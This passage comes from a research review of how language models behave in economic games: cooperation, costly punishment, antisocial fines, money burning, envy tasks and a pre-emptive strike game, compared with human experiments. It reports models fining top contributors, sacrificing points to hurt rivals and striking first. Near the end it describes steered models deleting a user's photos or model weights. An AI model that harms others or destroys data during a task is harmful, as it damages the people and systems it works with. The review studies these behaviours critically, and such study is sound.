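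Li and Shirado point out that the order of the options may have affected these results. Option A always meant cooperating or punishing, so a model that tends to choose the first option would look both more cooperative and more punitive. Option order can't fully explain the results, since GPT-4o chose Option B in 87 percent of its second-party trials and DeepSeek-V3 chose it in 97 percent of its prisoner's dilemmas.

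### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all five pairs of models and in all three cooperation games. Li and Shirado similarly found that GPT-4o cooperated less when asked to reason in steps before choosing. In the public goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent with no extra steps to 33 percent with fifteen. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by about 58 percent. Over ten rounds of the game, groups of four GPT-4o copies earned an average total of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 copies earned 740.

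Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. Second-party punishment fell in all five pairs, by between 9 and 39 percentage points. Third-party punishment fell from 98 to 59 percent between GPT-4o and o1, and also fell in the Gemini and Qwen pairs. It rose slightly in the other two, from 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and from 97 to 100 percent for Claude. Those models had little room to punish more, so the increases show little more than that reasoning didn't reduce punishment.

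The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models also demanded more in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek's average minimum offer rose from 10 points to 22, and Claude's from 20 to 22. The average minimum fell in the other three pairs, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

Claude and Qwen provide the best evidence on the effect of reasoning, because only the reasoning setting changed. With reasoning on, both punished less when they were the ones wronged. As third parties, Qwen punished in 59 trials instead of 100, but Claude punished in all of them. Reasoning therefore doesn't affect every model's willingness to punish for others in the same way. The effect may depend on what a model's training taught it to consider when reasoning.

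### When punishment is private

An observer might also punish to look trustworthy. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o agents in a game from a 2016 human experiment by Jordan and colleagues. The researchers programmed a player called the Helper to keep all of its $10 rather than share it with someone else. The agent can pay $2 to take $6 from the Helper. A new player then decides how much money to entrust to the agent. The experimenters triple that amount, and the agent decides how much to return.

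In the human experiment, a reputation for punishing was valuable. People entrusted 62 percent of their money to punishers and 45 percent to people who hadn't punished. The extra trust was justified, because punishers returned 45 percent of what they received, while the others returned 37 percent.

Cross and colleagues built agents in which the model answers several prompts, then uses those answers to decide. Without personas, every agent punished the Helper, even at a fairly high temperature. Li and Shirado found a similar rate for GPT-4o, 98 percent, with different instructions and a different price for punishing. As an observer, GPT-4o therefore seems to usually punish selfish behavior toward someone else.

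The researchers then gave each agent a background and personality, and asked it to describe how it weighed fairness against maximizing its own payoff. They also prompted the agent to consider what kind of person its partner was. With both additions, punishers and non-punishers differed in the same direction as they do among people. New players entrusted 50 percent of their money to punishers and 41 percent to non-punishers, and punishers returned 55 percent of what they received, compared with 45 percent for non-punishers. When agents had personas but no prompt about the partner, players trusted both groups equally.

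In the public version, agents knew that the next player would learn whether they had punished, and 64.8 percent punished. The rate fell to 48.9 percent in the private version, where the researchers told agents that the next player would not find out. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to reputation and see the remaining punishment as a sign of a strong intrinsic motivation to enforce fairness.

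The difference does show that an audience affects GPT-4o's choices when it plays a person. Reputation would explain about a quarter of the punishment in the public version. The effect is broadly consistent with people's tendency to punish more in public. But GPT-4o may have learned that tendency from the research literature, and the prompts stated clearly whether the choice was public or private. Cross and colleagues present the result as a prediction to test on people.

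The remaining 49 percent is less convincing as a measure of an intrinsic motive, because the rate depends heavily on the personas. Without them, every agent punished. A different mix of backgrounds could have left 20 percent or 80 percent punishing in private. Even people who punish in private may do so out of a habit they formed when others were watching.

### Do reasoning models punish less?

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning often makes models less willing to punish, while Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models punish about twice as often as people. These findings are compatible because a reasoning model can punish less than its non-reasoning counterpart but still more than most people. Li and Shirado compared reasoning models with other models and had no human participants.

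As in Li and Shirado's study, the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested punished less often on average. The punishment rate was 86 percent for GPT-3.5 and 68 percent for o3-mini, and 82 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The OpenAI comparison is weak evidence about reasoning, because o3-mini is a year newer than the version of GPT-3.5 they used, and GPT-3.5 seemed to misunderstand the price of punishing. The DeepSeek models are more closely matched, and their rates differed very little. When the researchers removed the personas, both punished in 83 percent of rounds.

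The DeepSeek models also behaved similarly in the two studies, though the studies may have used different releases. Both models punished nearly every wrong in Li and Shirado's third-party game and nearly every unequal split in Liu and colleagues' game. This matters because the two games had quite different instructions, payoffs and prices.

The results for OpenAI's reasoning models are harder to reconcile. When o3-mini had to give up a tenth of its points to punish, it punished 89 to 95 percent of unequal splits, depending on the split. In Li and Shirado's game, o1 had to give up only 6 percent of its points, yet it punished in only 59 percent of trials. Neither the points given up nor the seriousness of the wrong can explain why o1 punished less often, since o1 gave up a smaller share and taking 50 points from someone is worse than keeping 16 of 30.

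Deterrence should also have made o1 more willing to punish. Li and Shirado's prompt says that future interaction is uncertain, so a fine might improve the other player's behavior later, while Liu and colleagues promised a new pair of players every round. (In repeated public goods games, though, model agents mostly fine high contributors and the fines don't raise contributions, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).)

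The remaining possible explanations are the models, which were trained differently, and the wording of the prompts. Liu and colleagues' prompt could have encouraged punishment because it labeled which splits were unfair, included questions about emotions and used punishment as the sample answer. Their personas had a small opposite effect, lowering o3-mini's punishment rate from 75 to 68 percent.

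Cross and colleagues' results show that prompts can strongly affect how much the same model punishes. Personas and privacy together cut GPT-4o's punishment from 100 percent to 49 percent, a bigger drop than the one between GPT-4o and o1. Testing o1 and o3-mini with both sets of instructions would show whether the difference between them comes from the models or the prompts.

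## Punishment in groups over repeated rounds

When a group plays many rounds, a fine can change how its target behaves in the next round. In public goods games, fines between human players usually keep contributions high. In most of the language-model groups researchers have tested, fines left contributions unchanged or lowered them, and some models fined the players who had contributed most.

### What a fine does

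Most of the model experiments use rules like those in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008). The contribution stage matches CORE Econ's four-player game: each player starts with 20 tokens, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. After seeing the contributions, each player can assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. A point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target. Players never learn who punished them.

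Suppose Ann contributes 20 tokens, Ben and Carla contribute 15 each, and Dan contributes nothing. The project holds 50 tokens and pays each player 20. Ann now has 20 tokens, Ben and Carla have 25 each, and Dan has 40. Ann then assigns Dan four points, and Ben and Carla assign him two each. Dan loses 24 tokens, so he and Ann both end with 16, while Ben and Carla end with 23 each.

Dan would have earned more by contributing. The 15 tokens he kept would have earned him only 0.4 × 15 = 6 in the project, so he gained 9 by keeping them. Three points cancel that gain, and he received eight. If he contributes 15 tokens in the next round, the others each earn 6 more, so even Ann recovers what she spent.

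Punishment initially leaves the group worse off and benefits it only if the fines raise later contributions. Each point destroys 4 tokens, counting the punisher's cost, so the eight points destroy 32. The players end with 78 tokens between them, less than the 80 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

Fines on contributors work against this. If Dan also received three points for contributing 15 tokens, he would lose 9 tokens to fines either way and would again be 9 tokens better off contributing nothing.

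### Groups of people

Fehr and Gächter had people play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing in the last round, and the rest contributed little. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment, and when the same four people stayed together, 82.5 percent of players contributed everything in the last round.

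Players fined free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's. The experimenters shuffled the order of contributions on the screen so that nobody could track a player across rounds and punish them for what they did in earlier rounds.

People also come to prefer groups that allow punishment. In a 2006 experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants choose between a group with fines and rewards and a group with neither. Participants initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds about 93 percent chose the group with them.

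Punishment works better in some places than in others. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 places. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in the least cooperative place to 90 percent in the most cooperative. Fines on free riders differed only slightly between places, but antisocial punishment, in which students fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, differed a lot. In some places, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. Antisocial punishment was sometimes common enough to cancel the gain from having fines. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

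Revenge explains part of this. A free rider can't see who issued a fine, but can guess that it was a high contributor. Herrmann and colleagues found that, across all 16 places combined, players who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, after controlling for the contributions of both punisher and target. When each place was analyzed separately, the effect was at least weakly significant in nine.

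### How much models punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the 2006 experiment for sets of seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, each copy chose a group and contributed up to 20 tokens. Each group's contributions grew by 60 percent, and its members shared the result equally. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens. One token bought either a reward, which gave another member 1 token, or a punishment, which took away 3.

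| Player | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 92.9% in the final rounds | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
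| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Most of the models usually chose the sanctioning group, although o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort did so less than half the time. All of them gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. (The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each.)

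The ratio doesn't measure how much a model punished, but the payoffs allow a rough estimate. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens. Without any punishment, an agent's average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. That comes to 51.2 for Llama, which averaged 46.8, so its agents bought about one punishment each per round. The same calculation gives slightly less than one for o1-mini, even though its ratio is ten times Llama's. Llama's ratio is therefore low because its agents gave a very large number of rewards. GPT-4o bought almost no punishments.

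GPT-4o also had few obvious targets for punishment. Every agent in the GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek and Llama groups always contributed more than 5 tokens. Copies of one model tend to contribute similar amounts, whereas groups of people contain both free riders and cooperators.

The option to reward probably mattered too, because GPT-4o and o3-mini punished readily in the one-shot games for observers described earlier, where they could only punish or do nothing. When agents design their own rules, they also seem to avoid having members punish each other. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents deliberated about rules for their group. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose, rather than having members pay to punish one another.

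Smaller open models punished heavily when they had no reward option. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of four agents play under nearly the same rules as Herrmann and colleagues. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97 percent of runs and spent 2.5 tokens each per round. At that rate, punishment costs each agent 10 tokens per round, most of the 12 tokens that full cooperation would add to its earnings.

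Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, possibly because all the agents in a group contributed the same amount and so nobody was free riding. Without the punishment option, every Qwen3-8B group contributed all its tokens and every Qwen3-14B group averaged half, with no variation between runs.

### What happens to contributions

Fines help people partly because contributions collapse without fines. Many people contribute only if others do, so a few free riders can gradually discourage the rest. Bin Tareaf ran a simple program that also contributes only if others do, and its contributions fell from 48 percent of the endowment to 7 percent over ten rounds.

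Language models mostly don't show this decline. Among the 11 models with complete data, contributions without punishment rose in seven, stayed the same in three and fell in one, so most groups had no decline for fines to prevent.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compares contributions with and without punishment in six sizes of Qwen 2.5 under Herrmann and colleagues' rules. In the human comparison data, the punishment option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. It lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in all six Qwen models.

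The contrast is partly due to different starting points. Without punishment, the Qwen models still contributed between 8 and 15.6 tokens in the last round, so most of them could not have gained 12. But all of them had room to improve, and none did. Punishment also increased human cooperation much less in some of the places that Herrmann and colleagues studied than in the comparison used here.

Bin Tareaf found larger declines. The punishment option significantly reduced final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a statistical comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Across 11 models, the ones that spent most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranks on the two measures, was −0.84. (A value of −1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly, with the biggest spender suffering the biggest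 drop.)

This correlation doesn't show that fines caused the drops, because agents may also have bought more fines when contributions fell. The two models that never punished strengthen the correlation but provide little evidence about how agents respond to fines, since no agent in their groups received one.

Bin Tareaf concludes that model groups respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. Whether this is right depends on who received the fines, which the paper doesn't report. If agents fined high contributors, contributing less was a sensible response. People behave similarly, in that fined free riders raised their contributions less in places with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.87).

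In at least one model, high contributions don't seem to depend on the threat of punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reran the Llama game once with punishments that removed 1 token instead of 3, and once with punishments that cost the punisher 3 tokens instead of 1. Llama's average contribution stayed between 18.4 and 18.9 tokens, almost the same as before.

### Who gets fined, and for what

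Of the three model experiments, only the one with Qwen 2.5 measured targeting and retaliation. The targeting slope is the change in punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so it is positive when high contributors were punished more. The retaliation correlation is between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

| Qwen 2.5 size (parameters) | Change in final contribution | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
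|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models mostly punished high contributors. The largest model punished low contributors more, as most groups of people do, and the other two showed little preference. Whom the models punished can't fully explain the drop in contributions, because the 3-billion-parameter model had the largest drop and a slope of almost zero.

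Antisocial punishment depends on how the target's contribution compares with the punisher's, so the slope doesn't quite measure it. An agent that contributes 18 tokens and fines one that contributes 14 is punishing a lower contributor, even if 14 is high for the group. An agent that fines everyone equally would produce a slope near zero while often punishing antisocially.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* argues that the antisocial fines are a reflex rather than revenge, because they appear in round 1, before anyone has received a fine. This explanation fits the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models but not the 7-billion model, which targeted low contributors in round 1 and high contributors overall, so its antisocial pattern must have developed later.

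The near-zero retaliation correlations are weak evidence about whether the models would take revenge, because the punishment prompt doesn't mention any fines the model received earlier. It lists what each player contributed in the current round, the price and effect of a point, and the fact that targets won't know who punished them. Unless the program showed the models their earlier fines some other way, the models didn't know about the fines and couldn't retaliate for them. Herrmann and colleagues' participants, by contrast, knew when they had been fined.

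Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did tell each agent how much punishment it had received in earlier rounds. They also gave the agents new identifying numbers every round, so an agent could become harsher in general but couldn't target a particular opponent across rounds. They don't report testing whether punished agents went on to punish more. They had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into 15 categories, which include avoiding retaliation but not taking revenge, so revenge would have been hard to identify from them.

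### Spite, confusion or wording

Simple spite doesn't fit the Qwen 2.5 results well. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, so a player who puts a negative weight of more than one third on others' money gains from every point, whoever receives it. Such a player would fine free riders and contributors the maximum of ten points each, and would have no reason to single out the biggest contributor. Inequity aversion fits even worse, because the biggest contributor has the least money before the fines.

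The spending in Bin Tareaf's experiment is also lower than simple spite would likely produce. An agent could assign up to 30 points a round, but the median was 2.5. An agent with a weaker or less constant wish to harm others might spend that amount, so the low median doesn't rule out every kind of spite.

Confusion is a more likely explanation for the smaller Qwen models' behavior. Their punishment prompt explains what a point does, but not that tokens in the pot benefit everyone. Without the earlier instructions, a model has little basis for judging whether it was good or bad that someone "put 14 in the pot". It might also treat the points as a score and give more to the players with the highest numbers.

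In another test that supports this, the prompt stated what the other players would contribute and asked the model for its own contribution. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, about the same as people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model added only 0.12 to 0.23. A model that hardly adjusts its contribution to what others give may not treat free riding as a reason to impose a fine.

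Models can punish the right players when someone tells them whom to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents received strategies written in ordinary language, and those with punishing strategies reliably identified and fined defectors. This does not show that models would work out the same strategies from the payoffs.

The prompt's wording also affects contributions, but harsher words don't consistently raise or lower them. The Qwen 2.5 experiment described the same fine as a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". For the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions were 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points", but for the 7-billion-parameter model they were 12.6 with "punishment" and 16.0 with "fee". Both differences are larger than any decline in the table, which uses the "deduction" wording.

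The direction of the decline is more reliable than its size. The researcher tested all four labels on four sizes of the model, and contributions were lower with punishment than without it in 15 of the 16 combinations. The targeting slope is less reliable because it also changed substantially with the wording. The "points" label would help test whether models treat points as a score, but the published figures for each label cover only contributions.

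The results are also less certain because the program recorded zero points whenever it couldn't read a model's punishment decision. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* treats this as a minor problem for targeting and retaliation, but false zeros scattered at random would push both measures toward zero. If a model gave unreadable answers more often in some situations than in others, the false zeros could also distort the pattern.

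Nobody has published figures on whom Bin Tareaf's models fined, so their fines are harder to interpret. Groups of Qwen3-4B agents contributed everything in the first and last rounds when they couldn't punish, but paid to fine one another when they could. If they also contributed everything in the first round with punishment available, any fines in that round fell on full contributors.

### Why the experiments disagree

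Of the three experiments, only the one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents reward each other, and their models mostly used rewards. The other two allowed only fines, and most of Bin Tareaf's models imposed them. Some models may tend to use whatever option the prompt presents. Adding a reward option to Bin Tareaf's game would test this.

The experiments also used different models. Bin Tareaf and the Qwen 2.5 experiment used open models of at most about 32 billion parameters, which can run on a researcher's own hardware. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used larger commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, as well as Llama 3.3 70B. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026.

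The same model can behave differently under nearly identical rules. Without punishment, Qwen2.5-7B contributed 15.6 tokens in the last round of the Qwen 2.5 experiment and about 9.6 in the last round of Bin Tareaf's, while Qwen2.5-14B contributed 12.5 and about 15.8. These differences of 6.0 and 3.3 tokens are larger than the effects of punishment in the Qwen 2.5 experiment. They probably come from differences in prompts and technical settings, so neither experiment reliably estimates how much a fine changes contributions.

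Punishment can raise contributions when a group contains both cooperators and free riders. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), one agent in each group of five acted as a manager with the power to fine and reward the others. Agents in groups of Grok 3 copies contributed something in 16 percent of decisions without a manager and in 100 percent with one. In groups of Qwen Plus copies, the share rose from zero to between 56 and 76 percent, depending on how the group got its manager.

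Those comparisons may overstate the manager's effect, because the agents could talk to each other in the groups with managers but not in the groups without them. Letting the agents talk without adding a manager raised Grok's rate to 95 percent and Qwen's to 62 percent.

The mixed groups provide a better test because their members could always talk. Each group combined five of six models, and Seyedin and colleagues ran the groups with and without an elected manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the mix without it. Managers could also reward members, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fines, but it does show that a manager who can impose sanctions can keep a likely free rider contributing.

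Fines from other players may also help some models. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) uses a donor game, in which one agent gives up resources so that another receives twice as much. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents appeared to end with somewhat more resources when costly punishment was allowed. These groups were already learning to cooperate without it, which may have made them better able to use fines than groups that never learned to cooperate.

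## Destroying another player's money for no gain

Some of the Qwen models fined the players who had contributed most, but in a public goods game there are several possible explanations for that besides spite. Economists designed money-burning and joy-of-destruction games to rule out those other explanations. People have played them for 25 years, and a fair number destroy money. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model plays either game.

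### Burning money that others didn't earn

*Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) reports that about two thirds of the participants in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment paid to burn other people's money. *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners* (Innovations Report) adds that most people burned money even when destroying one unit cost them 0.25 units. Zizzo and Oswald had expected burning to stop at that price. They estimate that the price elasticity of burning was mostly below one, so a 10 percent rise in price usually reduced burning by less than 10 percent.

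Simple spite could produce this weak response to price, because anyone whose σ (the negative weight on other people's money) is above 0.25 would burn at all four prices in the experiment.

But the choice of victims suggests that spite wasn't the only motive. Richer players lost more, and disadvantaged players mainly targeted those who had received gifts. Zizzo and Oswald conclude that many burners cared whether someone deserved their money, not just who had more. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no term for where money came from.

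Players who had gained the most burned the money of rich and poor players alike. A dislike of inequality can't explain why they burned the money of players who already had less. They may have expected others to burn their money, since everyone in the group could. In a 2003 experiment by Zizzo that Jeon and Mago review, only one player could burn money. People burned less in that experiment and responded more to the price of burning, though they still tended to reduce inequality.

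A recent one-sided experiment separates deservingness from inequality. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 491 British adults 40 tokens each. Participants could spend each token to remove 5 tokens from the 100-token bonus of someone who had counted emojis in pictures. Some of these targets had taken their answers from a language model. On average, participants destroyed 36 percent of the bonus when the target had used the model for every picture, and less when the target had used it less. All the targets had the same bonus and none could burn anything in return, so neither inequality nor fear explains why participants treated them differently.

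### When chance could take the blame

Abbink and Sadrieh removed the undeserved gifts. Their 40 students played in fixed pairs, for ten rounds in the open version and eight in the hidden one. Players destroyed some of their partner's money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 percent in the hidden version, where random losses usually hid what the partner had done.

Inequality doesn't explain the hidden destruction. Players with one questionnaire were the most likely to be behind, but they destroyed an average of 14.0 cents out of a possible 80, compared with 22.1 cents for those with two and 12.6 for those with three. None of the differences was statistically significant. Players also didn't destroy more after losing more in the previous round.

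In the open version, destruction declined after the early rounds and then rose sharply in the last round, when the partner could no longer respond. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had kept destruction low.

Fear of retaliation is probably only part of the reason. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) gave players equal endowments and only one round, so nobody could retaliate. Destroying money cost players a fifth of the damage. Even so, 10 percent did it in the open version, compared with 25.8 percent when the money might have been destroyed by chance anyway. Some people seem willing to do harm only if they can avoid looking or feeling responsible for it.

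They may also have felt they were doing less damage, because the victim might have lost the money anyway. That explanation doesn't work for Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, where the random loss came on top of whatever the partner destroyed.

Sharing responsibility has a similar effect. Jeon and Mago describe experiments by Bauer and colleagues with more than 10,000 people, in which destruction rose from roughly 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided in a group and nobody could trace the choice to one person. It fell again when people had to justify their choices to the group.

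### How much of it is fear

Many people who destroy their partner's money expect their partner to destroy theirs. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56.3 percent of those who destroyed money in the hidden version expected this, as did 85.7 percent in the open version. About 11 percent of all players in the hidden version, and between 1 and 2 percent in the open one, destroyed money without expecting their partner to do so. These figures rely on what players said they expected, which may be skewed because people who have just destroyed a stranger's money may find it comforting to believe the stranger would do the same.

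First-strike games, in which an attack also stops the victim from hitting back, show how strong the fear of being attacked can be. In Abbink and de Haan's game, according to Jeon and Mago, the destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players could strike and zero when only one could. Most of the destruction happened in the first round, and pairs who got through that round peacefully were much less likely to attack later. In Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi's simpler version, only 4 percent of players struck when the other player couldn't. When the researchers offered a defense against attack, most people who had previously struck chose it instead.

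Other one-sided experiments have found more destruction. Kessler and colleagues report a rate of 15.5 percent, and Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago found 11 percent in an online experiment with over 400 Americans. Price may explain some of the difference, because destruction was free in the American experiment but cost money in Abbink and de Haan's game.

These one-sided rates, from zero to about 15 percent, are the best human benchmark for spite. The average across experiments is higher, but it mixes spite with fear and resentment of undeserved wealth. Karakostas and colleagues collected 95 studies of antisocial behavior and found, according to Jeon and Mago, that people destroy money about 30 percent of the time when they can, and about 20 percent of the maximum amount. *Antisocial behavior in experiments* (Sanjaya, 2023) reviews 46 payoff-destruction studies and names both reducing inequity and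 pure spite as main motives.

Imaginary stakes may not matter much when comparing people with models. Jeon and Mago report that Masclet and Rebière ran the same tasks with real and hypothetical money. People destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but they responded to prices and inequality in much the same way in both cases.

### Giving up points to hold a rival back

The closest experiment with language models is about envy. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose among four options, each of which set how many points the model and a peer model received. They used three sets of payoffs. In the table, the model's own points come before the peer's.

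| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

Each model chose three times in a conversation. It first saw only the payoffs. The researchers then told it that it was leading or lagging, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it which option its peer had supposedly chosen and let it change its choice again. The 56 pairings of models and 16 combinations of cues gave 896 conversations for each set of payoffs.

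Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose option B every time under the constant-gap payoffs. Option B gives the model 1 point less than option A and gives the peer 5 points less.

This doesn't show that they valued the peer's loss, because moving from A to B also turns a deficit of 2 into a lead of 2. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an inequity-averse player prefers B if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. A player with simple spite prefers B if σ is above 0.2. A player who just wants to win might also prefer it. In its written reason, Claude mentions both the "modest advantage" over the other model and the fact that both gain points.

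Options C and D are more informative. Under the constant-gap payoffs, moving from B to C lowers both the model's and the peer's payoffs by 3 points and leaves the lead at 2. Neither inequity aversion nor a wish for a bigger lead would justify that. A player with simple spite would do it only if σ were above 1. Under the increasing-gap payoffs, the same move lowers the model's payoff by 2 points and the peer's by 3, so a σ above two thirds is enough.

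Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick as moving to options that imposed heavy losses on the peer and reduced its own payoff, especially under the increasing-gap payoffs. They also show Qwen3-30B switching from option A to option C after an aggressive move by the peer, which they interpret as prioritizing relative position. But option B would have given Qwen the same lead and 3 more points, so its choice looks more like retaliation, spite or a mistake.

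Some replies contained mistakes. In one published example, DeepSeek's chat model switched to D after a peer chose D, leaving itself with −3 points and the peer with −4. It wrote that this would limit the peer's lead to one point, but under these payoffs the model would be one point ahead. It also gave a second reason, which was to signal that the peer couldn't exploit it. Choosing B would have given the model 7 more points.

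The setup also gave the models a reason to compete. The system prompt presented the task as a 100-point evaluation, and later prompts included each model's standing against its rival. A model that lowers its rival's score may only be trying to win, which isn't spite even if the model loses points by doing so. The final choice also followed a move by the rival, so it could be revenge.

The scores that Ramamoorthy and colleagues calculate don't resolve this. One of them, called "self-first", rises as a model gives up more of its own points. Another, which measures the lead, falls from 1 to 0.8 between the constant-gap and increasing-gap payoffs even if the model chooses B under both. The researchers also call Mistral Small 3.2 cooperative for reliably choosing B under the constant-gap payoffs, but say that Claude's ethical language for the same choice may mask competition. The number of times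 each model chose C or D in the first turn, before it had any information about the rival, would be more useful evidence of spite.

The models also answered envy questionnaires adapted from human psychology. On one, their average ratings for feeling envious of a better-performing model ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. A model gives up nothing by giving such ratings, and items such as "It eats me up inside" already put the emotion into words.

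### Striking first

*Measuring AI Sociality* (Goto, 2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five economic games, including a pre-emptive strike game. In this game, the model names a second between 0 and 100 at which to attack, or answers 101 to stay peaceful. Whoever attacks first gets 1,400 points and leaves the other player with 500. If nobody attacks, both get 1,500. Each model played the game 5,000 times against an opponent described as human and 5,000 times against one described as an AI.

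Against humans, GPT-3.5 attacked at about 40 seconds on average. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely attacked humans, with the two GPT models averaging close to 100 seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked other AIs almost immediately, and Gemini 2.0 Flash attacked both humans and AIs immediately.

By attacking immediately, a player gives up 100 points to make a peaceful opponent lose 1,000, so one with simple spite will attack if σ is above 0.1. Fear of being attacked explains an immediate attack equally well. If the opponent attacks with probability p, waiting earns 1,500 − 1,000p points on average, while attacking immediately earns 1,400 if nobody else is faster. A player who cares only about its own points should therefore attack if it thinks p is above 0.1.

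Goto had no condition in which only the model could attack. In the human experiments, nearly all the attacks disappeared when only one player could attack, so Gemini and Claude may well also have attacked to avoid being attacked. Goto fairly describes the game as a measure of preventive aggression.

The Gemini result also needs checking because Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nothing in Goto's dictator game but an average of 47 points out of 100 in Li and Shirado's. An answer of 0 means keeping everything in the dictator game and attacking at once in the strike game, so a tendency to answer 0 to Goto's prompts, or a problem in reading the replies, could have produced both results.

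The averages also don't show how GPT-3.5 behaved in individual runs. A mean of about 40 seconds could come from attacking at 40 seconds every time, or from attacking immediately in 60 percent of runs and never in the rest.

Simulated wars offer even less evidence about spite, because destroying the opponent usually benefits the attacker. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) includes a crisis in which, according to the prompt, the side that strikes first will probably survive and the side that hesitates faces annihilation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only the model's country has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game with no risk of retaliation.

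### Why other results can't fill the gap

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) is the one study that has given models the chance to do harm for no reward, though not in an economic game. Qwen 2.5 models could press buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights. Without any intervention, the larger models pressed them in 0 to 5 percent of trials. After the researchers changed the models internally, mainly by adding a vector for pain to their activations, the rate rose to between 51 and 94 percent, even when the button offered nothing in return.

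The low starting rate suggests these models don't ordinarily seek out obvious harm. But deleting someone's photos is plainly wrong, and an assistant may avoid it for that reason yet still remove points in a game. The altered models also deleted their own weights, so a motive aimed at others doesn't explain the deletions well. Tagliabue and colleagues think the vector mostly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm.

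Ultimatum games can't settle the matter because a refusal doesn't reveal its motive. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, which the researchers' method converted into an extremely large "envy" parameter, but the model may simply have favored the word "reject".

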